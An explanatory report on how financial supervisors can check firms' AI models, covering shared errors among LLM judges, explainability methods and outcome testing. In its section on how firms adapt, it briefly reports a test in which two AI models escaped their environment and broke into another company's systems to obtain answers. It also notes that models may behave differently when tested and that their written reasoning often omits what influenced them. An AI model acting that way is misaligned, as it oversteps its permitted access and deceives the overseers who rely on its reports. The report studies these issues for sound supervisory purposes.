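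Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the number of inputs on which at least two programs would be expected to fail at 127 if failures were independent, about a tenth of the actual number.

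About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, several students remembered the case where the angle between the points is zero but forgot the one where it is 180 degrees. Using students from two universities did not help, since all the common faults that the researchers analysed involved programs from both. The student with the most experience of this kind of software also made several of the shared mistakes.

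The programs shared no code, so the most likely explanation is that some parts of the problem were harder than others. Similarly, a subtle flaw in a credit model is hard for the bank's validators, an inspector and an LLM to notice, so their misses will overlap to some extent whatever technology they use.

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. Knight and Leveson had tested only one problem, and they wrote that several versions might still be better than one, though less reliable than the theory predicted.

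In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They combined five coding systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 candidates, of which 48 delivered a program that passed the first 200 tests. In the million further tests, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The main cause was a geometrical shortcut. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them.

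Different coding systems made this mistake in different languages. Among pairs of programs that each failed at least once, 87 of the 158 pairs from different systems (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of the 52 pairs from the same system (65%). Using a different system therefore gave little protection against identical failures.

Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This is the best evidence that imperfect diversity can help, but the average is misleading because more than half of all the failures came from one very poor program. It failed 10,469 times, and two better programs could always outvote it. Voting did far less to correct mistakes that programs had in common. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, and 32% of the groups failed at least once. For a supervisor, this suggests that a second AI system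 is good at catching the mistakes of an unusually bad one but much worse at catching mistakes that most systems make.

### How often LLMs make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of LLMs, also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. It compared the answers of 71 LLMs to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, it counted only the questions both got wrong, because two good models will naturally agree on many right answers. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have picked the same one 33% of the time. The actual figure was 60%. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of which had more options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

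Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but accuracy had a larger effect. In the first set, sharing a company raised this agreement by about two percentage points, while a typical increase in either model's accuracy raised it by about five. Two accurate models from rival companies may therefore share more mistakes than an accurate and an inaccurate model from the same company.

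Kim and colleagues also had 20 LLMs rate how well 60 job applicants suited 30 jobs, which is closer to what a lender does with loan applications. They measured each model's error as the gap between its rating and a human one, and for a typical pair of models these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. That is very high, but job ratings are subjective. If the human raters had unusual tastes, all the models would appear wrong in the same direction.

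*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more careful measure of similarity, (c − e) / (1 − e), where c is how often two models agree and e is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they agree completely. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

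The researchers applied this measure to 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. They also asked nine LLMs to mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the marked models' actual accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

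Kim and colleagues describe how this can happen without favouritism. A judge with no answer key marks an answer right if it matches the one the judge would have given. If the judge and the model it is grading share an error, the judge marks the wrong answer right. A supervisor's LLM could approve a bank's document for the same reason.

### Do newer models share fewer mistakes?

The models in the 2025 studies are now old. Better models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes they still make overlap at least as much as those of weaker models.

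In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine LLMs from seven model families how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, k judges with an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges, which comes to 2.2 for the nine LLMs. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise this number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

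When all nine LLM judges agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. A supervisor that treats agreement between several LLMs as near-certainty would therefore seriously underestimate the risk of error. By a rough estimate, a panel of ten human annotators provided about as much information as four to six independent ones, so a person may be a better second check than another LLM.

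Some of these sentences are ambiguous, and the annotators' majority answer is not always clearly right. But even on items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine LLMs provided only as much information as 2.7 independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models on a different task, choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, were right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

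This figure probably overstates the problem somewhat. The three models together were wrong on so few of the 400 items that mistakes in the answer key could matter a lot. Two such models would both be marked wrong on roughly 5% of the items, and if the key were wrong on 3%, most of those shared errors would actually be correct answers. Hossain and colleagues found that random mistakes in the key made little difference to their results for a group of ten weaker judges, but weaker judges make so many real errors that a few false ones have little effect. A supervisor would have the same problem if it tested its tools against old inspection files that contained mistakes.

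### Do models favour their own writing?

Another version of the circularity argument is that an LLM will assess its own text more leniently than other text. This would matter if a bank drafted its submissions with the same LLM that the authority used to assess them.

The first detailed experiment seemed to confirm that models favour their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to compare summaries of news articles without revealing who had written them. Each model tended to prefer its own. GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from those of people and other models 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better, their preference for those summaries grew roughly in proportion.

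But a model may also pick its own bad answer because it can't tell which answer is better. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations with a control. They took questions where the judge had given the worse answer and replaced that answer with an equally poor one from another model. If the judge favoured its own work, it should have chosen the substitute less often than its own answer. On average, about 90% of the apparent self-preference remained after the swap, and only about half of the earlier findings were still statistically significant.

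Some real self-preference remained, particularly in a few of the larger models, but most of the effect comes from judges that can't solve the problem themselves. Hiding the author's identity, or paraphrasing a bank's report before the LLM reads it, would do little for a supervisor, because an LLM that can't validate a credit model will judge a validation report poorly whoever wrote it.

### When a shared model matters less

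The experiments mostly compare systems that do the same task, whereas a supervisory tool and a firm's model often do different ones. The invented lender's scoring model makes errors because it was trained on few loans to recent arrivals. An LLM that reads the lender's validation report makes errors when it misses a sentence or misinterprets a statistical test. There is no obvious reason for these errors to coincide, and the LLM could easily detect a gap in the report that has nothing to do with how the scoring model works.

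The lender's system for checking its model is the one most likely to share the supervisor's errors. If the lender's validators rely on an LLM, that LLM may have failed to detect the same gap as the supervisor's tool. A supervisor therefore needs to know what AI the lender uses for validation as well as for lending.

| What the firm uses AI for | What the supervisor does | Likely overlap in errors |
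|---|---|---|
| Scoring loan applications | Has an LLM read the validation report | Low |
| Drafting the validation report with an LLM | Has a similar LLM read the report | High |
| Scoring loan applications | Scores them again with a model trained on the same loans | High |
| Scoring loan applications | Compares refusal rates across groups with a database query | Low, if the data identify the groups |

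These ratings follow from how the systems work, and nobody has measured them.

An LLM may be able to usefully check the work of another copy of itself if the two have different information. Suppose a lender's LLM drafts a validation report from repayment figures, which exclude everyone the lender refused. The supervisor tells its own copy that the lender refused 80% of recent arrivals and 30% of other applicants, and asks whether the report explains the gap. The lender's LLM could not have raised the problem because it did not have these figures, whereas the supervisor's copy has them and is asked a much narrower question.

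Goel and colleagues provide some indirect support for this. They trained stronger models on answers from clearly weaker ones and found that the stronger models gained more when the two had initially made different mistakes. The experiment tested training rather than checking, so it shows only that a weaker model may contain knowledge that a stronger one lacks.

### Would a different model family help?

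The simplest remedy is for the supervisor to use a model from a developer that the firm doesn't use. This protects the supervisor from mistakes peculiar to one model and from an outage that would stop both sides' work at once. It is also easy to try. Perez-Cruz and colleagues ran the same LLM five times, so their runs were not independent checks, but they note that their prompt works with any other leading model.

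There is only weak evidence that using a model from a different family makes errors much more independent. In Kohli's panel, the correlation between models' errors was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different families, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three models from Google.

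*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested the idea more directly by having a second LLM audit the fact-checking verdicts of a first, the judge. Auditors from a different model family did not share fewer errors with the judge. The two-stage system improved most, by ten percentage points, when its errors overlapped least with the judge's, and by only three points when they overlapped most. The ten-point improvement came from pairing a cautious model with a more decisive one, not from switching families. The experiment compared only six set-ups, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

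*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) cites experiments in which several language models voted on whether financial text was positive or negative. Voting improved the results only marginally, which the researchers attributed to a lack of independence among the models.

Mixing strong and weak models produces more independent errors but also more work. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.07 between the errors of the leading models and those of small open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. The leading models were wrong on about 11% of items and the small ones on 34%. By the joint-miss formula, two leading models would both be wrong on about 5.3% of items, and a leading model and a small one on about 4.8%. But the mixed pair would disagree on 35% of items instead of 11%, and somebody would have to settle each disagreement. At least with models this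 weak, reducing joint errors by half a percentage point doesn't justify three times as much work.

### Plain rules and fresh data

A rule, such as a database query that compares refusal rates, is a better candidate for a second check. It does not depend on an LLM's judgement, so it cannot repeat an LLM's misreading of a report. It also gives the same answer every time, and anyone can inspect it. But it finds only what somebody thought to look for. If the supervisor's staff and the lender's validators share a mistaken idea of what to test, the rule will contain the same mistake.

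Fresh data can expose errors that come from shared training data. A supervisor could ask the invented lender to approve a random 200 of the 1,600 recent arrivals it would otherwise refuse, and record who repays. A correct model would have approved 1,000 of the 1,600, so the sample should contain about 125 people the lender would have wrongly refused. Reanalysing the old loans could not reveal this as clearly. The lender would lose money on some of the new loans, the results would take months or years, and the supervisor might not have the power to demand the experiment.

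New data may also be the only way to fix a mistaken standard of correctness. When a lender accepts people it used to refuse, their repayments can show that past inspectors and the lender's validators, who lacked this evidence, were wrong. Another model trained on the old files would only reproduce their error.

### Measuring the overlap

A supervisor should measure shared errors directly, because brand names, prices and technical descriptions are a poor guide to them. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. A supervisor could use planted faults as the examples, like those used to estimate recall. The firm would run its own check on them, and the supervisor would run its tool and count the faults that both miss.

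The set needs more than a few dozen faults, but it doesn't have to be huge. With 200 faults and miss rates of 10%, the supervisor should expect about two joint misses if the errors are independent and a clearly higher 11 if their correlation is 0.5. With only 50 faults, a correlation of 0.5 would still produce at most one joint miss 23% of the time, and the supervisor might wrongly conclude that the checks were independent.

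The most useful figure from such a test is the share of the firm's misses that the supervisory tool catches, which the tool's overall recall does not show. Measuring this share requires no assumption about correlation. At a miss rate of 10%, a firm would miss only about 20 of 200 planted faults, so a supervisor would benefit from pooling results from several firms that use the same check. It could then compare how well an LLM, a plain rule and an hour of an inspector's time catch the faults that the firms missed.

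## Can a supervisor see inside a firm's model?

A supervisor can use planted faults to measure how often a firm's checks go wrong, but not to find out why the firm's model refused a particular applicant. To learn that, the supervisor has to examine the model, either by getting an explanation of its decisions or by giving it test cases and comparing the answers. No authority is known to do this routinely with an AI tool, so the evidence comes from one unfinished project, research on explanations in general, and calculations on the invented lender.

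In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 79% of regulators called the ability to explain and interpret AI models important or critical to their objectives. But only half of financial firms used an explainability method, a technique that estimates which inputs led a model to its output, and 52% of AI vendors said that their financial clients had little or no expertise in these methods. As of July 2026, Canadian banks and insurers had less than a year to show regulators how their AI makes decisions (Friesen, 2026, *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*).

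### Project Noor

The main attempt to build a model-testing tool for supervisors is Project Noor, which the BIS Innovation Hub's Hong Kong centre launched in August 2025. According to the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Noor* (2025), it aims to give supervisors independent, practical tools for evaluating the inner workings of the AI models that banks and other firms use. Its partners include the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises Hong Kong's banks, and Britain's FCA. HKMA's *Calendar of Events 2025* also lists the Saudi Central Bank as a partner.

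The planned prototype combines explainability methods with risk analytics. It would explain a model's logic in plain language and charts, showing which factors influenced a decision and how sensitive the decision is to each. Supervisors could use it to check whether a model is transparent, treats similar customers consistently and copes with unusual inputs. According to Central Banking's *Supervisors to work with tech sector on AI transparency project*, the project concentrates on consumer banking, so it is aimed at firms like the invented lender.

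No test results for Noor have been published. The partners were still developing the tool in March 2026, according to Chu (2026) in *Keynote Speech at ALB Hong Kong Regulatory and Compliance Summit 2026*. The BIS's contribution to the Cambridge report in April gave findings only from workshops with central banks, supervisors and firms. Some participants had fairly mature explainability practices, but these were not standardised, and supervisors had no common language for discussing them. Participants thought Noor could be the start of a structured assessment that different supervisors could repeat, and they wanted it to support human judgement rather than replace it. These hopes are reasonable, but they are not evidence that the tool can find a fault.

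It is also unclear who will use Noor most. The BIS Innovation Hub presents it as a tool for supervisors, while the HKMA describes a toolkit for the banking sector that would support both banks and regulators. The HKMA (2025) says lessons from its generative AI testing programme with banks guided the start of Noor. If a bank has already run the toolkit on its model, a supervisor would learn more by running it on new test cases than by repeating the bank's work.

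### How a Shapley value divides up a refusal

One of the most common explainability methods uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a group's gains among its members. For a credit model, the method divides the difference between an applicant's score and a reference score among the model's inputs.

Suppose the invented lender's model has only two inputs, income and the length of the domestic credit record. It gives a score out of 100, and the lender refuses anyone below 50. An applicant has a one-year record and earns €24,000. The reference is a typical customer with a ten-year record who earns €30,000. The calculation needs the model's score for every combination of the two:

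| Credit record | Income | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | €30,000 | 75 |
| One year | €30,000 | 55 |
| Ten years | €24,000 | 70 |
| One year | €24,000 | 40 |

The applicant scores 35 points less than the typical customer. To divide up those points, start with the typical customer and change one input at a time. If the record changes first, it costs 20 points (75 to 55), and the lower income then costs another 15. If the income changes first, it costs 5 points, and the shorter record then costs 30. An input's Shapley value is its average effect over the two orders:

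- credit record: −(20 + 30) / 2 = −25 points
- income: −(5 + 15) / 2 = −10 points

The values add up to the full 35-point gap. The order matters because this model penalises a low income more heavily when the record is short, and averaging over the orders splits that extra penalty equally between income and record length.

With more inputs, the average runs over every order in which they could change. An exact calculation needs scores for all 2ⁿ combinations of n inputs, or about a million for 20 inputs. SHAP, the usual software, therefore uses sampling or shortcuts that suit particular types of model. SHAP was among the most widely used methods in a 2024 survey of British financial firms, according to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute.

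A Shapley value does not predict what would happen if one input changed. With a ten-year record, this applicant's score would rise by 30 points, not 25. The calculation may also need scores for people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with a fifteen-year credit record. The model's training data include no such person, so its score for one may mean very little.

### Faithful, plausible and stable explanations

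An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, plausible if it sounds reasonable to its reader, and stable if small changes to the applicant's details change it only slightly. A supervisor looking for faults needs faithfulness most, but it is the hardest of the three to check.

Suppose the lender tells its supervisor that it refused most of the recent arrivals because their incomes were too low. This explanation is plausible, because lenders often refuse people for that reason. It is also stable if every recent arrival gets a letter giving the same reason. But it is unfaithful if the model marked them down mainly for their short credit records. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible, for example if it says that the model penalises people for applying at three in the morning and the model does so.

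Instability in an explanation is harder to interpret. If the model counts every record shorter than two years as short, applicants with records of 23 and 25 months get very different scores, and a faithful explanation has to change just as abruptly. Instability is a flaw in the explanation method only when the explanation changes and the model's behaviour doesn't.

*Managing explanations* lists unfaithfulness and instability among the known limits of these methods. Explanations may also fail to hold for a wider population, and there is no universally accepted measure of whether one is correct or complete. A supervisor can still partly check an explanation by changing the input it identifies as the cause and running the model again. If the explanation attributes a low score to income, but raising the income does not change the score, something is wrong.

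A supervisor could also build several scoring models, plant a penalty on one input in each, much as it would to estimate recall, and count how often the explanation method ranks that input first. A poor result would be a good reason to drop the method, but a good result would be weaker evidence that it works on a firm's model, which may be far more complicated than the ones the supervisor built. Firms can also deliberately make explanations misleading, so a supervisor should be able to produce its own.

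### Four explanations of one refusal

Different methods can give different reasons for the same decision even when none of them is wrong. One example is the applicant with the one-year record, assuming that the lender's model treats all records shorter than two years alike and that the score rises evenly between the two incomes in the table.

The Shapley calculation depends on the choice of reference customer. Compared with another recent arrival who has a one-year credit record and earns €30,000, the applicant scores 15 points lower, and the whole difference comes from income. The credit record gets a value of zero because both people have a one-year record.

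Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) is another common method. It makes slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, has the model score them and fits a simple formula to the scores. If the copies have records of between nine and 15 months, they all fall below two years, so the formula gives the record no weight. If the changes were wide enough to take some copies past two years, the record would appear important.

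A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. Here the lender might tell the applicant that an income of €28,000 would have been enough. This is true and may be useful to the applicant, who can't quickly build a ten-year record.

| Explanation of the same refusal | Credit record | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, compared with a typical customer | −25 points | −10 points |
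| Shapley value, compared with another recent arrival | 0 points | −15 points |
| LIME with small changes | No effect | 2.5 points per €1,000 |
| Counterfactual | Not mentioned | Approval at €28,000 |

All four explanations are true of the model, but only the comparison with a typical customer would alert a supervisor to the credit record. Changing the reference customer cuts the record's share of the gap from 71% to zero. A supervisor therefore has to specify the comparison before the firm runs the method, or the explanation may be accurate but based on a different comparison from the one the supervisor needs.

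Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% said they had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. Many practitioners dealt with conflicting explanations by using rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method. Such rules are a poor basis for a finding against a bank, because the bank could respond with another method that points to a different factor.

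*Managing explanations* suggests that firms may need to use several explanation methods. This helps if each one answers a separate question. A validator needs to know how the model behaves overall, while a refused customer wants to know what would have changed the decision. Taking a majority vote among the methods makes much less sense. Three of the four explanations in the table give the credit record no role, so the vote would clear the model.

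### What regulators might accept instead

Some models need no separate explanation method. A small decision tree, for example, is a set of if-then rules that an inspector can follow. In *Managing explanations*, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that regulators could require such models for critical activities, or require adequate explainability methods for more complex models. They also suggest that developers justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than a simpler one.

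The more controversial proposal is a conditional waiver. A firm could use a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. The firm would have to compensate with other safeguards:

- frequent tests of whether the model gives consistent results, some of them by outsiders
- continuous monitoring of its outputs
- stricter data management and more human oversight
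- circuit breakers, which stop the model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions
- readiness to withdraw the model quickly if a serious flaw appears

For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, regulators could allow AI only for some types of exposure or set a stricter output floor. The floor limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement, which limits the damage from a bad model even if no one understands the model. Under Basel III, the floor is 72.5% of the requirement under the standard method, so if that method requires €100 million, the bank's models can't bring the figure below €72.5 million.

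The argument for waivers is that a ban on every hard-to-explain model would also keep out models that predict losses better and make banks safer. This is a fair point about soundness, but it works less well for conduct, as the invented lender shows. Its model gives the same answer every time, so it passes the consistency tests. Its outputs are steady, so monitoring raises no alarm and no circuit breaker trips. It may well predict repayment better than a simpler model among people who received loans, the only people on whom the lender can compare the two. The model could therefore get a waiver for its performance while wrongly refusing 1,000 people a year. Waivers need at least one more condition, a comparison of results across groups of customers.

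Regulators can reasonably set a higher standard where a mistake would do more harm. *Managing explanations* recommends tying the standard to the risk of the use. Singapore's new guidelines similarly let firms take approaches proportionate to their risk profiles, according to Central Banking's *Singapore issues guidelines for ‘responsible use’ of AI* (2026).

Models from outside vendors cause difficulty under any of these rules, because the vendor may refuse to reveal how the model works. *Managing explanations* cites a British survey in which half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because third parties had supplied it. Japan's guidelines recognize that firms may have to validate such a model with the best information available. But under the standards of the United Arab Emirates' central bank, a firm that does not fully understand a third-party model must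 not consider it fit for purpose. Read literally, the Emirati rule would exclude almost every commercial LLM.

### Why an LLM's stated reasons are weak evidence

A scoring model has a fixed list of inputs, while an LLM takes free text as input and calculates with billions of internal values. Unlike a scoring model, an LLM can also generate fluent explanations of its outputs, which makes it tempting to ask for its reasons and put the answer on file.

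An LLM generates an explanation of its output in the same way as any other text. *Managing explanations* warns that the reasoning steps newer models write out may resemble human reasoning without reflecting how the models reached their conclusions.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, measured how often models' written reasoning leaves out something that influenced their answers. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Someone who read the reasoning would usually not have learned what changed the answer.

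Both models are nearly two years old and the questions were unrelated to credit, so supervisors shouldn't apply these percentages to a bank's current system. The experiment's design is more useful to them than its results. It shows how to find what caused an answer by changing one thing and seeing whether the answer changes, and how to check the model's written reasons against that finding.

The same approach works for agents, which are LLM systems that carry out a series of steps, such as opening files and querying databases. Suppose a lender uses an agent to read loan applications and recommend a decision. The supervisor could prepare two versions of one application, identical except that one has a one-year credit record and the other a ten-year record, and run each 50 times, since an LLM's answers vary. If the agent recommends refusal in 30 runs with the one-year record and 15 with the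 ten-year record, the gap is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 19 points. The length of the record therefore influences the recommendation, even if the agent's written explanation attributes it to income. The supervisor should run the test in a copy of the system so that the agent can't send real letters or change real accounts.

The agent's log is also useful, as long as the software records each step automatically. It can show that the agent never opened the applicant's payslips, even if the agent wrote in its summary that it had weighed them. But the log doesn't show how much each document affected the outcome.

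Researchers are also trying to work out what happens inside LLMs, using an approach called mechanistic interpretability. *Managing explanations* describes work by Anthropic that partly traces the intermediate steps between a particular question and the model's answer. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) interviewed two Barclays analysts who have a method for monitoring AI in this way. This kind of tracing requires access to the model's internal values, which a bank generally doesn't have if it rents the model from an outside provider.

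Michael Hsu, a former head of the OCC, has called for banks and regulators to focus more on decisions when they deal with LLMs, according to *Former regulator urges new approach to AI explainability*. So far, few LLMs seem to make the decisions that matter most to customers. Participants in the Noor workshops reported little appetite for using generative AI or agents in high-stakes work, partly because some supervisors had yet to issue detailed guidance. Authorities that use LLMs will face the same difficulty with explainability when they have to give reasons for their own decisions.

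### Testing what the model does

In outcome testing, a supervisor examines the model's answers to chosen cases rather than an explanation of those answers. Three versions of the test would each reveal something different about the invented lender.

Matched applicants are pairs of applications that differ in only one attribute. A supervisor could take 500 real applications from recent arrivals and make a copy of each with a ten-year credit record. The model would refuse about 400 of the originals. If the short record explains the whole difference between recent arrivals and other applicants, the model would refuse only about 150 of the copies. The roughly 250 reversed decisions would show that the short record caused those refusals, and the supervisor would not need to choose a reference customer or interpret a Shapley value.

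The result depends heavily on which attribute the supervisor changes. If the pairs differed only in the date the applicant moved to the country, the model might not reverse any decisions, because that date is not one of its inputs. The lender could then truthfully report that its model ignores migration, even though the credit record acted as a proxy for the date. The supervisor should therefore vary every input that tends to differ between the two groups, separately and together.

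Stress inputs are extreme, missing or unusual values. The supervisor could lengthen the credit record in one application month by month, from zero to ten years. For the applicant in the worked example, the score would stay at 40 up to 23 months and then jump to 70 at 24. That jump is a good reason to ask the lender why one month matters so much. The supervisor could also leave fields blank, because a model may treat a missing foreign credit history as a bad one. These tests are good at finding thresholds and breakdowns, but they don't show how many real customers are affected.

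Matched applicants and stress inputs can't show that the refusals are wrong, because people with short records may in fact repay less often. To find out, the supervisor needs its own test data with known results. It could collect applications from 1,000 recent arrivals and 1,000 other people, all of whom borrowed from other lenders and repaid in full, and run them through the model. If the model refused 750 of the recent arrivals and 250 of the others, it would be wrongly refusing recent arrivals three times as often as other good borrowers.

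Such data are expensive to collect and have their own bias, because other lenders also chose whom to accept. If those lenders took only the safest recent arrivals, the supervisor can learn little about the rest from the sample. The sample should also include people who failed to repay, so that the supervisor can measure how many bad borrowers the model correctly refuses. Despite these limits, this is the only one of the three tests that compares the model's answers with what borrowers did rather than with its answers on other cases.

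Explanations are still useful for deciding what to test, because nobody can try every combination of inputs. Averaging Shapley values over all 2,000 recent arrivals, compared with typical customers, would probably put the credit record near the top of the list. The supervisor could then confirm it with matched applicants. An explanation used this way doesn't have to be perfectly faithful, because a wrong suggestion wastes only a few queries. Clearing a model because its explanations looked sensible would be much riskier.

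### What access each test needs

How much a supervisor can find out depends on what the firm lets it use. For the invented lender, the levels of access would compare roughly as follows:

| Access | What the supervisor can do | What it would find | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Read the validation report and the description of the training data | The validators tested only people who received loans | Anything that nobody wrote down |
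| Past decisions | Compare refusal rates across groups | A gap of 80% against 30% | The cause of the gap |
| Queries | Run matched applicants, stress inputs and its own test data, or use SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals | The short credit record causes the refusals, and many of them are mistakes | Why the model learned this, and faults that no query touches |
| The model and its training data | Read the code, trace internal calculations, retrain the model | The training data contain few recent arrivals | Faults hidden in calculations too complex to follow |

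Query access offers the best balance between what a supervisor can test and what a lender must disclose. It is enough for all three kinds of outcome test and for the most common explainability methods, and the lender doesn't have to hand over its code. The number of queries needed varies widely between methods. Testing 500 matched pairs takes 1,000 queries, while calculating exact Shapley values for one applicant would take about a million if the model has 20 inputs.

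Full access is justified when the supervisor needs to know how to repair a model or when explanations from queries keep changing. *Managing explanations* cites research which found that explanation methods that alter inputs tend to be less stable than those that use gradients. A gradient measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each input, and calculating it directly usually requires access to the model itself. However, a supervisor with the whole model also needs staff who can understand it, and an inspector with only a week can learn little from a few million internal values.

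To query the lender's model, a supervisor could send the lender a file of test applications to run and get the decisions back. This doesn't require a direct connection to the lender's computers. But the lender might run the file on a different version of the model from the one it uses for customers, and some models behave differently when tested. To catch a wrong version, the supervisor could mix in 200 real applications from the previous month whose decisions it already knows. If the lender hasn't changed the model since then, all 200 decisions should match.

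## How firms adapt to the supervisor's tools

A lender that expects its supervisor to send test applications has good reason to do well on them, whether or not it treats real customers any better. Supervisory tools in general are designed to detect signs that accompanied past breaches. Firms that know or guess those signs can often change them without changing their conduct, which makes the tools less accurate. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical patterns tend to break down when an authority uses them for control.

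The best evidence on how firms adapt comes from banks' estimates of their own credit risk and from companies' published filings, so it concerns firms in general. There appears to be no study of how firms respond to a supervisor's AI tool, or to any tool that examines their AI models.

### Why a tool can look better as it gets worse

The tool in the earlier example caught 450 of 500 breaches among 100,000 cases and raised 4,975 false alarms. Suppose firms learn to disguise half of the breaches, and the tool flags only 20% of the disguised ones. It now catches 275 breaches, so its recall falls from 90% to 55%. Suppose also that honest firms tidy up their returns to avoid pointless visits, which halves the false alarms. Precision then rises from 8% to 10%. Staff who follow up the flags will think the tool is improving, and a test on the old data would still show a recall of 90%.

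Real improvement, by contrast, can lower the tool's precision. If firms ended 400 of the 500 breaches because of the tool, it would catch 90 of the remaining 100 but still raise roughly 5,000 false alarms, and its precision would fall to about 2%. Precision alone therefore can't show whether firms are evading the tool or behaving better, but a fresh random audit of unflagged cases could.

### Misreporting, tuning and accidents

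Suppose the supervisor flags any lender whose refusal rate for recent arrivals is more than 20 percentage points higher than its rate for other applicants. The hypothetical lender refuses 80% of the 2,000 recent arrivals who apply and 30% of everyone else, so it needs to reduce the 80% to 50% to avoid being flagged.

The lender could misreport its refusals. If staff recorded 1,200 of the 1,600 as withdrawn applications, the return would show 400 refusals among 800 applicants. Somebody at the lender would know the figures were false, and an inspector could prove it from the application files.

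The lender could also change its lending to suit the supervisor's measure. Suppose it offered 600 of the refused applicants a €100 loan instead of the €2,000 they wanted. Refusals would fall to 1,000 out of 2,000, and managers might sincerely believe they had done what the supervisor asked. Every figure in the return would be true, so an inspector who checked it against the files would find nothing wrong.

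The same thing could also happen without anyone intending it. If the lender's software retrained the model every month and kept whichever version earned the most without triggering a flag, it might arrive at the €100 loans. Supervisors who interviewed staff would then find no plan to avoid the flag.

So far the evidence for such accidents comes from tests of AI agents, not from lending. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes a test at OpenAI in July 2026 in which two models escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the test's answers. An ordinary credit-scoring model can't do anything like this because it only turns inputs into a score. But the process that selects the model can still favour a version that does well on the measure for the wrong reasons.

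### How German banks estimated their own risk

The strongest evidence that firms adapt to a supervisor's measure predates today's AI. From 2007, the Basel II rules let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. A central input was the probability of default, the chance that a borrower would fail to pay within a year. A lower estimate reduced the capital the bank had to hold against the loan.

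Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, studied the introduction of model-based capital rules in Germany, using the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 adopted the new rules. They had to move their loans across one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model, so for several years the same bank had some loans under the new rules and some under the old. The bank estimated default probabilities for both, but the estimates affected its capital requirement only under the new rules.

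This made it possible to compare two banks that lent to the same company in the same year, one under each set of rules. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default, so their estimates should have been similar. But the estimates that affected capital were 22–29% lower, which reduced the capital requirement by 12.5–17.5%. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for the loans under the new rules, an increase of 76%.

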